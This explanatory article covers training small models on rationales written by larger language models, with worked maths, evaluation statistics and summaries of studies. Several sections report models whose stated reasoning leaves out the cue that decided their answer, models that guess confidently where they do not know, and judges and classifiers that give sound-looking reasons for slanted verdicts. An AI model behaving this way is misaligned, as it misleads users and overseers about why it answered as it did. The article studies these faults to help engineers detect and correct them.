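# Training models on unreliable explanations written by language models

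## What a generated rationale is and how its errors reach another model

A rationale is a text in ordinary language that gives reasons for an answer or a label. Large language models, the neural networks behind today's chatbots, write rationales on request, and since about 2022 researchers have used those texts to train smaller models. Training a smaller model (the student) on the output of a larger one (the teacher) is called distillation. Older distillation passed on only the teacher's answers, but with rationales the student also receives the teacher's reasons, which can be wrong.

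A student might have to label as true or false a post claiming that a shark swam down a flooded motorway after last night's storm. An engineer first gives the post to the teacher and asks for a verdict with reasons. The teacher usually reasons step by step before giving its verdict, a format called chain of thought. It might write a useful rationale, noting that the same story has gone round after several earlier storms, that the post names neither the road nor the photographer, and that it is probably false. The teacher might also write that the weather service has confirmed the sighting when it has not. This is a hallucination, a false or unsupported statement presented as fact. Or it might write that the post "makes a sensational claim", which fits thousands of posts, including true ones. The engineer collects such rationales for a few thousand posts whose true labels people have already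 established, and trains the student on the posts, labels and rationales together.

Cost is the most obvious reason not to leave the whole job to the teacher. *CoPE* (2025), a paper on a small model for labelling online content, notes that platforms earn very little per post but must moderate every one automatically and quickly. For a different task, *Iterate on an LLM, Serve on an SLM* (2026) puts the cost of a large teacher at roughly $1.90 to $7.70 per thousand decisions, and that of a tuned student with 8 billion parameters at $0.19 to $0.38 if its hardware is kept fully busy. At those rates, a platform with a million posts a day would save thousands of dollars daily by using the student.

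Rationales also contain knowledge that a small model lacks. A student trained only on labels has to infer from many examples why shark stories tend to be false, whereas a rationale can include the reason. Hsieh, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Distilling Step-by-Step!*, tested this with rationales from PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, and a student with 220 million. On a benchmark that tests whether one sentence follows from another, the student trained with rationales needed only 12.5% of the training examples to beat a student trained on all of them with labels alone. A student that can write rationales can also give users explanations with its answers, which Li, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations from Large Language Models Make Small Reasoners Better*, list as a benefit alongside low cost.

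### Two routes into the student

Training adjusts a model to lower its loss, which measures how far its output is from the desired one. The usual loss here is cross-entropy, the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct output. A student that gives the right label a probability of 70% has a loss of 0.36, and one that gives it 10% has a loss of 2.30. We write x for the post, y for its true label, r for the rationale, f for the student and ℓ for the cross-entropy.

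When the rationale is a target, the student learns to write it. Hsieh and colleagues train on two tasks at once, with a prefix on the input that selects which output the student should produce:

total loss = label loss + λ × rationale loss

The label loss is the average of ℓ(f(x), y) over the training set, and the rationale loss is the average of ℓ(f(x), r), computed over the tokens (word fragments) of the rationale. The engineer chooses λ, the weight on the rationale loss. Li and colleagues instead weight the two tasks by α and 1 − α, which is equivalent to setting λ = (1 − α)/α. After training, the engineer asks the model only for the label and no longer needs the teacher or the rationales.

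The balance between the label loss and the rationale loss matters because a label is one or two tokens long and a rationale can be a hundred. In *Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding*, Shi, Bian and colleagues (2025) found that averaging the loss over all tokens together made the rationales dominate it. Their smallest student scored 70.5 that way, below the 73.4 it reached when trained on labels alone. Averaging the loss separately over labels and rationales, then adding the two averages, raised the score to 77.0.

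When the rationale is an input, the student reads it along with the post and predicts the label:

loss = average of ℓ(f(x, r), y)

This design doesn't reward the student for reproducing the rationale, but Hsieh and colleagues rejected it because the teacher must write a new rationale for every post the student judges. *ShriNep@EEUCA 2026* (2026) describes a classifier for toxic messages that tries to keep the benefit without this requirement. It reads the teacher's rationale during training but only the message in use. The paper acknowledges the resulting shift in inputs. A student that has come to depend on the rationale must then judge messages without it.

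An error affects the student differently along each route. If the rationale is a target, the student is trained to produce the invented confirmation from the weather service. The error is then mixed into the student's parameters with everything else it has learned, and nobody can later remove it for one particular post. How much the error harms the label depends on whether the student writes the rationale first. In the two-task design, the student predicts the label straight from the post, so a bad rationale can affect the label only through the parameters that both tasks share. A student that writes its rationale before its label is more exposed, because the label then depends on what it has just written.

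*Rethinking Synthetic Rationale Supervision for Disease Prediction* (Su, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured that exposure in students trained to predict dementia within five years from health records. The score was the chance that a student ranked a random future patient above a random control, so guessing would score 0.5. Across 504 configurations, students that learned labels alone averaged 0.734, and students that wrote a free-form rationale first averaged 0.604. A clinical expert had rated a sample of the teacher's rationales as accurate, so poor teaching material does not explain the drop. One student scored 0.738 with the rationale before the label, 0.814 with the same rationale after it, and 0.782 with labels alone. The most likely explanation, which Su and colleagues favour, is that the student's own imitations of the rationales misled it even though the originals were sound.

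If the rationale is an input, the student receives a new one with each post, along with any errors it contains. During training, the student learns from the true labels how much to rely on rationales, and its parameters store that degree of reliance. If rationales often point to the wrong label, the student lowers its loss by relying on them less, so this route suits methods that teach discounting. However, the student can rely on rationales too much if those in training were better than the ones it receives in use. This happens with answer leakage, where the teacher saw the true label before writing the training rationales.

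### Random error and slant

Suppose a teacher's rationale points to the right label for 70% of posts, and an engineer collects three rationales per post and uses the majority label to avoid relying on any one of them. If their errors are independent, the majority is right for 78.4% of posts, because all three are right for 34.3% (0.7³) and exactly two are right for 44.1% (3 × 0.7² × 0.3). If all three share the same errors, the figure stays at 70%.

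Some teacher models show preconception bias, meaning that they lean towards one verdict before weighing the case, and this shapes the explanation. A teacher that tends to call any striking claim false might produce rationales that are right for 95% of false posts and 45% of true ones, which again averages 70% on an even mix. With three rationales per post and no other link between their errors, the majority is right for 99.3% of the false posts but only 42.5% of the true ones, an average of 70.9%. Voting therefore raises overall accuracy by less than one percentage point and lowers accuracy on true posts.

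Training on rationales as targets has a similar weakness. Random errors vary from post to post, so their effects on the student tend to cancel as the training set grows. But if the rationales share a consistent slant, the student learns it more thoroughly with more data.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge the logical relation between sentences, on a thousand pairs with a hundred human labels each. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391. A standard formula from survey statistics, k/(1 + (k − 1) × correlation), converts this into 2.18 effectively independent votes for k = 9 models. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model and about 94% expected from independent voters with the same individual accuracies. These models gave verdicts without explanations,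 but a rationale's stance is also a verdict, and there is little reason to expect the errors in three rationales from similar teachers to be more independent.

Mixing teachers from different companies looks like the obvious remedy. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give an exact formula for how often two judges are wrong together. With error rates p₁ and p₂ and correlation ρ between the errors, it is

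p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

If two judges each err 30% of the time, both are wrong in 9% of cases when their errors are independent and in about 17% at Kohli's average correlation. When Gorbett and colleagues paired models across families, the correlation fell from 0.36 to 0.26 under one method of reading verdicts from the models' internal states, but the rate at which both models accepted the same false claim fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. Under another method, that rate rose slightly. Stronger teachers may not reduce shared errors either, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that more accurate models have more strongly correlated errors.

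### What a doubtful rationale is worth

A model discounts a rationale by letting it change the verdict only as much as its reliability warrants. Let q be the probability that the rationale's stance, the label it supports, is right. If true and false posts are equally common, a rationale for "false" multiplies the odds of "false" by q/(1 − q). In logarithms, this means adding ln(q/(1 − q)), the log-odds that the stance is right, which is the rationale's weight. Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, trace this rule to Nitzan and Paroush, who showed in 1982 that adding up votes with these weights minimises errors if the voters err independently and their reliabilities are known.

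Suppose the student assigns an 80% probability to "false" from the shark post alone, then receives a rationale for "true" whose errors are independent of the student's.

| Reliability of the rationale (q) | Log-odds weight | Chance of "false" afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.20 | 31% |
| 0.7 | 0.85 | 63% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 80% |
| 0.3 | −0.85 | 90% |

At q = 0.5 the rationale is no more informative than a coin toss, and the student should ignore it. At q = 0.3 it is wrong often enough to be useful again, because an argument for "true" is now evidence for "false". The student can only use it this way if true labels are available. Without them, nobody can tell a teacher at 0.3 from one at 0.7, since swapping the names of the two labels turns one into the other. The same calculation determines which label to favor when rationales for the same case disagree. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025), which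 applies this weighting rule to answers from language models, proves that it reduces to a plain majority vote when the sources are equally reliable.

In practice, an engineer has to estimate q, for example by counting how often a teacher's rationales were right on labelled posts. With a small sample, the estimate can be badly wrong. Three right out of three gives an estimate of 1 and an infinite weight. Berend and Kontorovich show that when reliabilities are unknown, no decision rule is best for every value they might take. For very small samples, they use a cruder weight, the estimated reliability minus one half.

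A single average would be of limited use anyway. The same teacher may be much more reliable on a hoax that has circulated for years than on something that happened last night, so the student needs an estimate of q for each post and rationale. It has to learn this from cues in the text, which may not carry over to new material. Gorbett and colleagues trained a detector to find claims that two models had both wrongly accepted. On a ranking scale where 0.5 is guessing, it scored 0.82 on the kind of data it had trained on and between 0.64 and 0.66 on datasets it had not seen. Shared errors also cause trouble, because adding the weights of two rationales that repeat one mistake counts the same evidence twice. Kohli tried established weighting methods on the nine-model panel, and even with the correct answers available they closed at most 11% of the gap to independent voting.

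### Reading the test scores

Studies in this field mostly report accuracy, the share of test cases a system labels correctly, or macro-F1. For the class "false", precision is the share of posts labelled false that are false, and recall is the share of false posts that the system labels false. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2PR/(P + R), and macro-F1 averages the F1 scores of all classes with equal weight. Macro-F1 is useful when one class is much more common than another. If 90 of 100 posts are true, a system that always answers "true" has an accuracy of 90%, but its F1 is 0.95 for true posts and zero for false ones, so its macro-F1 is 0.47. Another formula, also called macro-F1, averages precision and recall over the classes and then takes the harmonic mean of those averages. *Macro F1 and Macro F1* (2019) shows that the two formulas can differ by as much as 0.5, and *A Closer Look at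 Classification Evaluation Metrics* (2024) notes that many papers use the second, so scores from different papers are not always comparable.

Researchers use ablations, experiments that remove one part of a system and measure again, to find out which part is responsible for its score. On a hard set of sentence pairs, Hsieh and colleagues got 49.58% accuracy with the two-task design, 43.58% without rationales, and 43.50% with the rationale and label joined as one long output. The gain on this set depended on keeping the label and rationale separate, which a comparison with only the no-rationale version could not have shown.

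Differences of a point or two need more care, because a test set is a sample of the cases a system might be given. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error of an accuracy s on n independent questions as √(s(1 − s)/n), and a 95% interval as 1.96 standard errors either side of s. At 80% accuracy on 500 posts, the standard error is 1.8 points and the interval runs from about 76.5% to 83.5%. Quadrupling the test set halves the standard error and the width of the interval.

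Li and colleagues trained a student model, T5-base, in several ways. On 1,221 commonsense questions, its best score with rationales was 64.50%, compared with 63.05% without. Each score has a standard error of about 1.4 points, roughly the size of the gain. They averaged the scores over five training runs, which reduces the uncertainty from training but not from the choice of questions. Their gains on two other datasets are stronger evidence than this one margin. Miller recommends comparing the two systems question by question, which is a fairer test of the gap. Systems tend to get the same questions wrong, so this comparison gives a smaller standard error for the difference.

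The simple formula can also be too optimistic. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests with 100 questions and found that the formula's 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. For sets below a few hundred questions, they recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one. The formula is less accurate still when questions share a source. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, drew 100 arithmetic problems from 100 templates and found that the standard deviation of the score between draws was 2.7 points. When the 100 problems came from only ten templates, it was 9.2 points. Fact-checking data can have the same problem, since a thousand test posts may repeat a few dozen rumours.

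## Evidence that models' explanations are often false or slanted

How much a student model should trust a teacher model's explanations depends on how often they are wrong and whether the errors are biased in one direction. Hallucinations are the easiest errors to count, because researchers can ask a model questions with known answers and grade its replies.

### How often models guess

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a benchmark from a firm that compares AI models, does this with questions on subjects such as law, health, business and software. The model may answer or admit that it doesn't know. The firm then calculates

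hallucination rate = incorrect answers / (incorrect answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

The rate is the share of questions the model answered wrongly, out of all those it didn't answer correctly, so it measures how readily a model guesses when it doesn't know.

Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) reported a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at its maximum effort setting. Three weeks earlier, the same company's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

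Astra's hallucination rate of 59% is the share of wrong answers among the questions it either got wrong or declined, not among all questions. A model that answers 95 questions out of 100 correctly and the other five wrongly has a rate of 100%, because it never declined, while a model that gets ten right and nine wrong and declines the other 81 has a rate of 10%.

Published figures allow an estimate of the overall error rate for some models. Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly and gave wrong answers to 11% of the rest, which is 4.6% of all questions. Artificial Analysis also publishes a net score, the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, which was 48 for Claude Opus 5.5. If Opus got a share a of the questions right and half of the rest wrong, then a − 0.5(1 − a) = 0.48, so it got about 65% right and 17% wrong.

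| Model | Hallucination rate | Right, of all questions | Wrong, of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% | about 65% | about 17% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% | 58% | about 5% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | 48% | about 2% |

Opus knows more than either Gemini model but also makes more false statements, so an engineer choosing a teacher would have to decide which matters more. The last column is the better guide for old hoaxes, but the hallucination rate is more relevant to new claims, such as the one about last night's shark, because the teacher can't know the facts.

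Neither figure applies directly to rationales, because the benchmark consists of separate questions, while a rationale contains several claims that nobody asked for. If a rationale contains five claims, each with an independent 5% chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false is 23%.

Hallucination rates also vary greatly with the test. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2%, then 2% a few hours later. Artificial Analysis put the same model at 50%. These figures are too far apart to be measures of the same thing, and an engineer can't do much with a rate without knowing what it is a percentage of.

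Models have improved on this benchmark. In November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) found that all but three of the models it tested were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one. By October 2026 the best net score was 54, even after the firm removed questions that had become too easy. But Opus and Carbon had nearly the same overall capability score and differed more than fourfold in how readily they guessed, so a lack of general ability doesn't explain that difference.

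### Why a model guesses

Kalai and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, attribute hallucination largely to how developers and benchmarks grade answers. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore scores 0.1 points on average, while declining to answer scores zero. Even a wild guess raises the expected score, so training that rewards high scores will encourage guessing.

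The remedy is to charge for errors. Suppose a right answer earns one point, declining earns zero and a wrong answer costs c points. A model with probability p of being right expects

p − c(1 − p)

points from answering. This is above zero only if p is greater than c/(1 + c). Kalai and colleagues propose choosing a confidence threshold t, telling the model what it is, and setting the cost at t/(1 − t). Substituting that for c makes c/(1 + c) equal to t, so answering pays only when the model's confidence is above t.

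| Threshold (t) | Cost of a wrong answer | Expected score for answering at 80% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −1.0 |

A model that is 80% sure should answer in the first three cases and decline in the last. Artificial Analysis gives the same reason for penalising wrong answers in its benchmark, where each wrong answer cancels a right one. This penalty of 1 gives a threshold of 0.5, so to get the best net score, a model should still answer whenever its confidence is above 50%.

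The rule works only if the model's confidence is accurate. If a model assigns 95% confidence to a false answer, it will give that answer at every threshold in the table. Penalties can therefore reduce a model's guessing, but they can't remove its confident errors.

An engineer collecting rationales usually creates the conditions that Kalai and colleagues criticise. The prompt asks for a verdict and reasons, often with no option to decline. If the engineer then checks only whether the verdict matches the true label, false statements such as the invented confirmation from the weather service stay in the training data whenever the verdict happens to be right. Older teacher models also knew less, and GPT-3.5 was weak at checking the facts in news.

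### Cues that the explanation leaves out

A rationale can also mislead even when every statement in it is true. The teacher may have reached its verdict because of an irrelevant detail, then selected facts that support it. Checking the facts won't reveal this, so researchers change the irrelevant detail, keep everything else the same, and see whether the verdict changes.

The best-known demonstration of this method is by Turpin and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. In one version, they showed a model several worked multiple-choice questions in which the right answer was always option A, then asked a new question. The pattern made the model more likely to choose A, and the model's step-by-step argument for A didn't mention the pattern. The same model answered differently without the pattern, so its stated argument couldn't be the whole reason for its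 choice.

The models in that study are now old, but newer ones that reason at length before answering also often leave out what decided their answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at Anthropic added hints about the answer to questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 about 39% of the time.

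Both studies inserted cues into questions that have one right answer. Labeling posts is a less clear-cut task for a teacher, and the irrelevant cue could be a publisher's name or an angry tone. Two studies from 2026 are closer to that situation.

### Labels that sway a judge

Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated*, tested whether models that judge texts invent reasons to fit a label. They gave five open models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, a document and two summaries of it, and asked which summary was better and why. In most experiments, one language model had written both summaries as paraphrases of each other. Two people checked 100 pairs, and one saw no clear winner in 94 of them and the other in 92.

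The researchers labeled each summary with its supposed source, either a language model or an older kind of program that copies sentences out of the document. They ran every comparison without labels, with the labels, with the labels swapped, and with "placebo" badges that looked credible but contained no useful information. The table shows the share of 1,000 comparisons in which each model preferred summary 1, which was labeled "language model" before the swap.

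| Judge | No labels | Labels | Labels swapped | Placebo badges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 54% | 100% | 80% | 96% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47% | 86% | 76% | 68% |
| Mistral-7B | 55% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 46% | 75% | 75% | 23% |
| Zephyr-7B | 51% | 100% | 100% | 92% |

Labels clearly changed the judges' verdicts. With 1,000 comparisons, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so chance can't explain a jump from 54% to 100%. However, a judge that simply favoured the "language model" label should have switched to summary 2 when the labels changed places, and none did. The judges reacted more to the presence of labels than to their content.

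It isn't clear why summary 1 kept winning. Tapwal and colleagues randomised the order of the summaries, which should have cancelled any preference for the one that came first. In their separate breakdown for pairs written by one model, swapped labels move the judges 21 to 25 points towards summary 2, which contradicts the counts in the table. The study is therefore good evidence that irrelevant labels can change a verdict, but not about which way they change it.

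In another check, the two summaries were identical and only their labels differed. The judges declared a tie in 976 to 987 cases out of 1,000. The labels alone had almost no effect here, and they seem to influence judges only when the texts differ at least slightly.

The effect of the labels was clearer when Tapwal and colleagues told the judges to assess accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency before deciding. Without labels, the judges called 71% to 84% of the pairs a tie, which is close to what the human checkers thought. With labels on the same texts, they called only 8% to 22% a tie.

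The evidence on the explanations themselves is weaker. Tapwal and colleagues took the cases in which a judge's verdict stayed the same and measured how far its explanation had moved once labels appeared. They converted each explanation into a list of numbers that represents its meaning (an embedding) and computed

distance = (1 − cosine similarity) / 2

which is 0 for matching explanations and 1 for opposite ones. The distances came out between 0.75 and 0.81. By the formula, this means a cosine similarity of −0.5 or lower, which would be very unusual for two short texts about the same pair of summaries. The figures may in fact be the share of explanations that changed by more than some threshold, a measure the paper also defines.

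They also checked whether each explanation's wording was closer to a description of the label that the cue favoured or to a description of the opposite label. The share of explanations closer to the favoured label was about 0.43 for Mistral, 0.25 to 0.35 for Llama and at most 0.10 for the other three models. An explanation with no lean could fall on either side, so these shares, all below one half, don't show that the favoured label shaped the wording.

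In a more informative test, the researchers lengthened one summary with redundant text. Judges asked for a direct verdict moved 4 to 11 percentage points towards that summary, and 30% to 55% of their explanations used language that matched the cue, for instance by treating length as detail. Asking for the four criteria first gave the judges more places to credit an irrelevant feature, and raised the shift to between 9 and 14 points and the share of matching explanations to between 48% and 70%.

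In the most resistant method, the judge wrote notes with quotations from the texts and couldn't change them later, and the scores were derived from the notes alone. Padding then moved verdicts by no more than 2 points. Much of this stability came from ties, which the judge declared in 82% to 94% of the unlabelled pairs. A tie is the right answer for two paraphrases, but a teacher that must call a post true or false can't declare one. The study also covers only summaries and small models, with one run per condition and no human check of the explanations, so its percentages shouldn't be applied to a large teacher judging posts.

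### The same sentence about different people

In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) changed one detail inside the text, the group it mentions. They used HateCheck, a published set of short test sentences that people have marked as hateful or not. It includes 421 templates, each with seven versions that differ only in the group mentioned: women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims or immigrants. The right label is the same for all seven versions, with 325 templates hateful and 96 not.

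In September 2026, Wang and Song gave the sentences to four commercial models from Chinese companies and asked each for a label, a confidence score and a brief reason. All four did well overall, with balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on hateful and on harmless sentences) between 0.953 and 0.966.

To look for slant, the researchers scored a model on each hateful template, giving it 1 if it missed the version about women and 0 if it caught it. They then subtracted the model's miss rate on the other six versions and averaged the result over all templates. The versions differ only in the group they name, so a template that the model misses for every group scores zero.

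| Model | Extra misses for women, in percentage points (95% interval) | Missed templates with contrasting reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Hy4 Preview | 8.3 (5.4 to 11.2) | 22 of 30 |
| DeepSeek Flash | 4.4 (2.3 to 6.6) | 9 of 16 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 1.6 (0.4 to 3.1) | 4 of 6 |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | 0.6 (−0.1 to 1.5) | 0 of 2 |

The last column shows contrasts between a model's rationales. Wang and Song counted a contrast when a model excused the sentence about women as personal, or denied that it targeted a group, but cited protected status when the same sentence named another group instead. For example, Hy4's rationale for "I really can't stand women like you" described "personal dislike toward a specific individual based on gender", but its rationale for the version with "trans people" described "strong aversion toward transgender individuals as a group".

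Some of this contrast is unavoidable, because a model that has answered "not hateful" has to give a reason, and the obvious one is that the sentence doesn't attack a group. The rationales therefore can't establish whether the model chose the label because it read the sentence as personal, or chose the label first and found a reason afterwards. But the models don't consistently apply the rule that insults aimed at an individual aren't hateful. They treated the same words about trans people the opposite way, and all four labelled as hateful some insults that HateCheck classifies as harmless because they attack an individual or a target outside the protected groups.

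Wang and Song then added HateCheck's definition of hate speech, which lists sex as a protected characteristic, to the prompt. This should have closed the gap if the models had only been unsure whether women counted as a protected group. Hy4's extra misses for women fell from 8.3 to 6.7 points and DeepSeek's from 4.4 to 2.6. Neither change was statistically significant, though the intervals are consistent with a real improvement of up to about 4 points. The contrast in reasons persisted in 20 of Hy4's 27 remaining misses.

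The same definition doesn't list immigration status, and Hy4 followed it closely. Its extra misses for immigrants rose from 2.9 to 6.7 points. It missed 13 sentences that it had caught before, and the reason it gave was that the definition doesn't include immigrants. That reason probably drove the verdict, since adding the definition changed both the explanation and the verdict. The same model, with the same prompt, therefore gave an explanation that looks honest for one group and a doubtful one for another.

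Unequal error rates alone don't prove slant. GLM wrongly flagged 10.4% of the harmless sentences about Black people, compared with at most 3.6% for any other group. The excess shrank to 3.6 points when Wang and Song compared only identical templates, so the raw gap came largely from differences in the mix of sentences about each group. Most of GLM's errors involved slurs that a group has reclaimed for its own use, which HateCheck includes for only some groups.

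The models' confidence scores didn't help identify the slanted cases. Mean confidence in wrong answers didn't differ systematically between groups, and MiniMax's confidence was at least 90% in 84% of its errors. An engineer who discarded low-confidence rationales would keep most of MiniMax's mistakes and do little to reduce the gap for women.

These results come from short, artificial English sentences, and Wang and Song didn't test any Western models. They classified the rationales by searching for set phrases, which can mislabel unusual wording. The gap in the verdicts doesn't depend on that search, so it is the more reliable finding. But the gap is small for two of the four models, so a slant in one teacher model doesn't prove that another has the same slant.

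### Three faults and what each does to a student

These experiments concern three faults, and a rationale can have any one of them without the others. A rationale so empty that it would fit almost any post may have none of them.

| Fault | Example with the shark post | How to test for it |
|---|---|---|
| False claim | "The weather service has denied the sighting", when it has said nothing | Check the statement against evidence |
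| Slanted verdict | The teacher calls a true post false because it calls most striking claims false | Compare verdicts with true labels, separately for each kind of case |
| Stated reason that did not drive the verdict | The teacher dislikes the publisher but writes about the missing photographer | Change the suspected cue and see whether the verdict follows |

A false claim harms a student most directly when the rationale is a target, because the student's explanations to users will then contain such claims. When the rationale is an input, the effect depends on which label the claim supports. An invented denial from the weather service pushes the student towards "false", which is correct if the post is a hoax. Training then rewards the student for relying on official denials, including invented ones. This reliance does harm later, when the teacher invents a denial of something that happened.

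Slant does more damage to labels. The teacher described earlier writes rationales that are right for 95% of false posts and 45% of true ones. On an even mix, its rationales for "false" are right 63% of the time (0.95 out of 0.95 + 0.55) and those for "true" are right 90% of the time (0.45 out of 0.45 + 0.05), which gives log-odds weights of 0.55 and 2.20. A student that reads the rationales and trains on correct labels can learn to give this teacher's "true" four times the weight of its "false", but a student that learns to write the rationales has no such weight to adjust. Reasoning models that lean towards "fake" when they judge news need the same kind of reweighting.

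Slant is harder to correct when it affects only some cases. Judging by Wang and Song's figures, roughly a quarter of Hy4's "not hateful" verdicts on sentences about women were wrong on their templates, compared with about one in twenty for the other groups and about 8% across all seven. These proportions depend on HateCheck's mix of sentences. A student with one level of trust for the whole set would rely on Hy4 far too much when the sentence was about women. It would need enough labelled examples about women to learn a separate level for those sentences.

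A stated reason that didn't drive the teacher's verdict is often harmless to a student model, because the student learns only from the text. If the photographer really is missing, that is useful to learn, whatever made the teacher write it. Faithfulness matters more to someone who wants to understand the teacher.

But an unfaithful reason can make slant harder to detect. If Hy4 wrote that it was excusing a sentence because the target was women, a student could learn to discount rationales containing those words. The reason it gave, "personal dislike", looks sound, and for some sentences it is. A student that learns it as a general rule may even start excusing the same abuse of trans people, which the teacher had caught. An engineer who reads the training rationales could also miss the slant, because each one seems reasonable by itself and the pattern appears only when someone puts another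 group into the same sentence.

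## What noisy rationales do to the model that uses them

A faulty rationale does harm only as far as a model relies on it. One way to measure that reliance is to compare a model's scores on the same questions with sound rationales and with faulty ones. In *Can Language Models Perform Robust Reasoning in Chain-of-thought Prompting with Noisy Rationales?*, Zhou, Tao and colleagues (2024) did this without training a model. They put the rationales in the prompt, inside worked examples of how to solve a kind of problem.

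### Faulty steps in worked examples

Each prompt contained three examples, each with a question, a rationale and an answer, followed by a new question. The dataset, NoRa, has 26,391 questions of three kinds: addition in base 9 or base 11, translating instructions such as "turn around right" into sequences of commands, and working out family relations.

Zhou and colleagues added two kinds of faulty step. An irrelevant step is true but useless, such as noting in the middle of a sum that Earth has five oceans. An inaccurate step is relevant but wrong, such as "13 + 8 = 21" in a base-9 sum. They left the questions, original steps and answers unchanged, so every example still ended in the right answer. The noise levels were 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8 added steps per original step, or two, four and six extra steps in an eight-step addition.

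The table gives GPT-3.5's accuracy in per cent. Where there are two figures, they are for the lightest and the heaviest noise.

| Task | No examples | Sound rationales | Irrelevant steps | Inaccurate steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base-9 addition | 7.2 | 46.4 | 39.3 to 26.6 | 23.2 to 6.0 |
| Base-11 addition | 5.5 | 23.9 | 19.1 to 10.7 | 14.0 to 3.6 |
| Commands, same length as in the examples | 8.8 | 32.7 | 28.1 to 23.0 | 29.1 to 22.7 |
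| Commands, longer than in the examples | 0.0 | 9.2 | 6.3 to 6.0 | 7.0 to 6.0 |
| Family relations | 40.0 | 45.7 | 44.3 to 41.4 | 36.7 to 28.3 |

Irrelevant steps lowered accuracy by 1.4 to 19.8 percentage points, and inaccurate steps lowered it by 2.2 to 40.4. The largest drop, in base-9 addition, eliminated nearly nine-tenths of the model's correct answers. On family relations, the model did worse with inaccurate steps at every noise level than with no examples, and the heaviest noise had the same effect in both kinds of addition.

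In another test, Zhou and colleagues swapped the rationales so that each example had a sound rationale for a different question. Base-9 accuracy fell to 34.5%, a smaller drop than even the lowest level of inaccurate steps caused. A few wrong steps in an otherwise fitting rationale seem to mislead a model more than a rationale that clearly belongs to another question.

Zhou and colleagues tested two ways of having the model find the errors itself. In one, the model reviews its own answer, and in the other, it first rewrites the prompt. On base-9 sums with inaccurate steps in the rationales, these methods raised average accuracy from 13.1% to 14.8% and 17.6%, respectively. When the rationales were sound, the same methods cut accuracy from 46.4% to 24.3% and 26.2%. Without outside feedback, the model could not identify which steps needed correcting, and it often made correct ones wrong.

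Self-consistency, which samples several answers and takes the most common, did better in most settings. It raised base-9 accuracy to 61.5% with sound rationales, but only from 6.0% to 7.5% with the heaviest inaccurate noise. Every sample comes from a prompt with the same faulty examples, so voting can't remove errors that the samples share. One method that did help on family relations had the model mask parts of the prompt and fill them in again. It raised average accuracy with inaccurate steps from 32.8% to 56.3%, but scored close to zero on the longer commands.

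### Contrastive denoising

Zhou and colleagues concluded that the model needs some help from outside, and looked for the least that would do. Their method, contrastive denoising, requires one example with a rationale known to be sound. It has four steps:

1. The model receives the sound example next to a doubtful one, with an instruction to follow the first and correct the explanation in the second. It produces five rewrites of each doubtful example.
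2. The method discards any rewrite that ends in a different answer from the original example, then picks two of the rest at random.
3. It builds two prompts from these rewrites, adds the sound example and the new question to both, and samples five answers in total.
4. The most common answer wins.

Across all the noisy settings, the full method raised GPT-3.5's average accuracy from 20.8% to 38.6%. On base-9 sums with inaccurate steps, adding only the sound example to the noisy prompt raised accuracy from 13.1% to 33.2%, and the full method raised it to 53.7%. About half of the gain in that setting therefore came from having one good example, and the rest came from rewriting and voting together.

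The second step checks only the answer, so some bad rationales get through. Zhou and colleagues print a rewrite by the masking method that wrongly gives the remainder of 14 divided by 9 as 8 but still reaches the correct total, so it would have passed. The check also depends on the examples having correct answers, as they always do in NoRa. A teacher's rationale for a post may argue for the wrong label, and a rewrite that keeps that label will also be wrong.

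The method also needs a model good enough to do the rewriting. It raised Gemini Pro's accuracy on base-9 sums with a moderate number of inaccurate steps from 21.2% to 76.7%. Llama 2, with 70 billion parameters, stayed at 2.7%. Mixtral's accuracy improved on family relations but fell from 16.3% to 8.7% on base-9 sums with irrelevant steps.

### Newer models

All of these models are old. The GPT-3.5 version dates from June 2023, and the other three models date from 2023 or the first weeks of 2024. *FACT-E* (Sun, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) reused NoRa's prompts on GPT-4o-mini, Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V3, but it compared remedies with each other and did not compare noisy prompts with clean ones. It is still unknown how much accuracy those three models lose to the noise.

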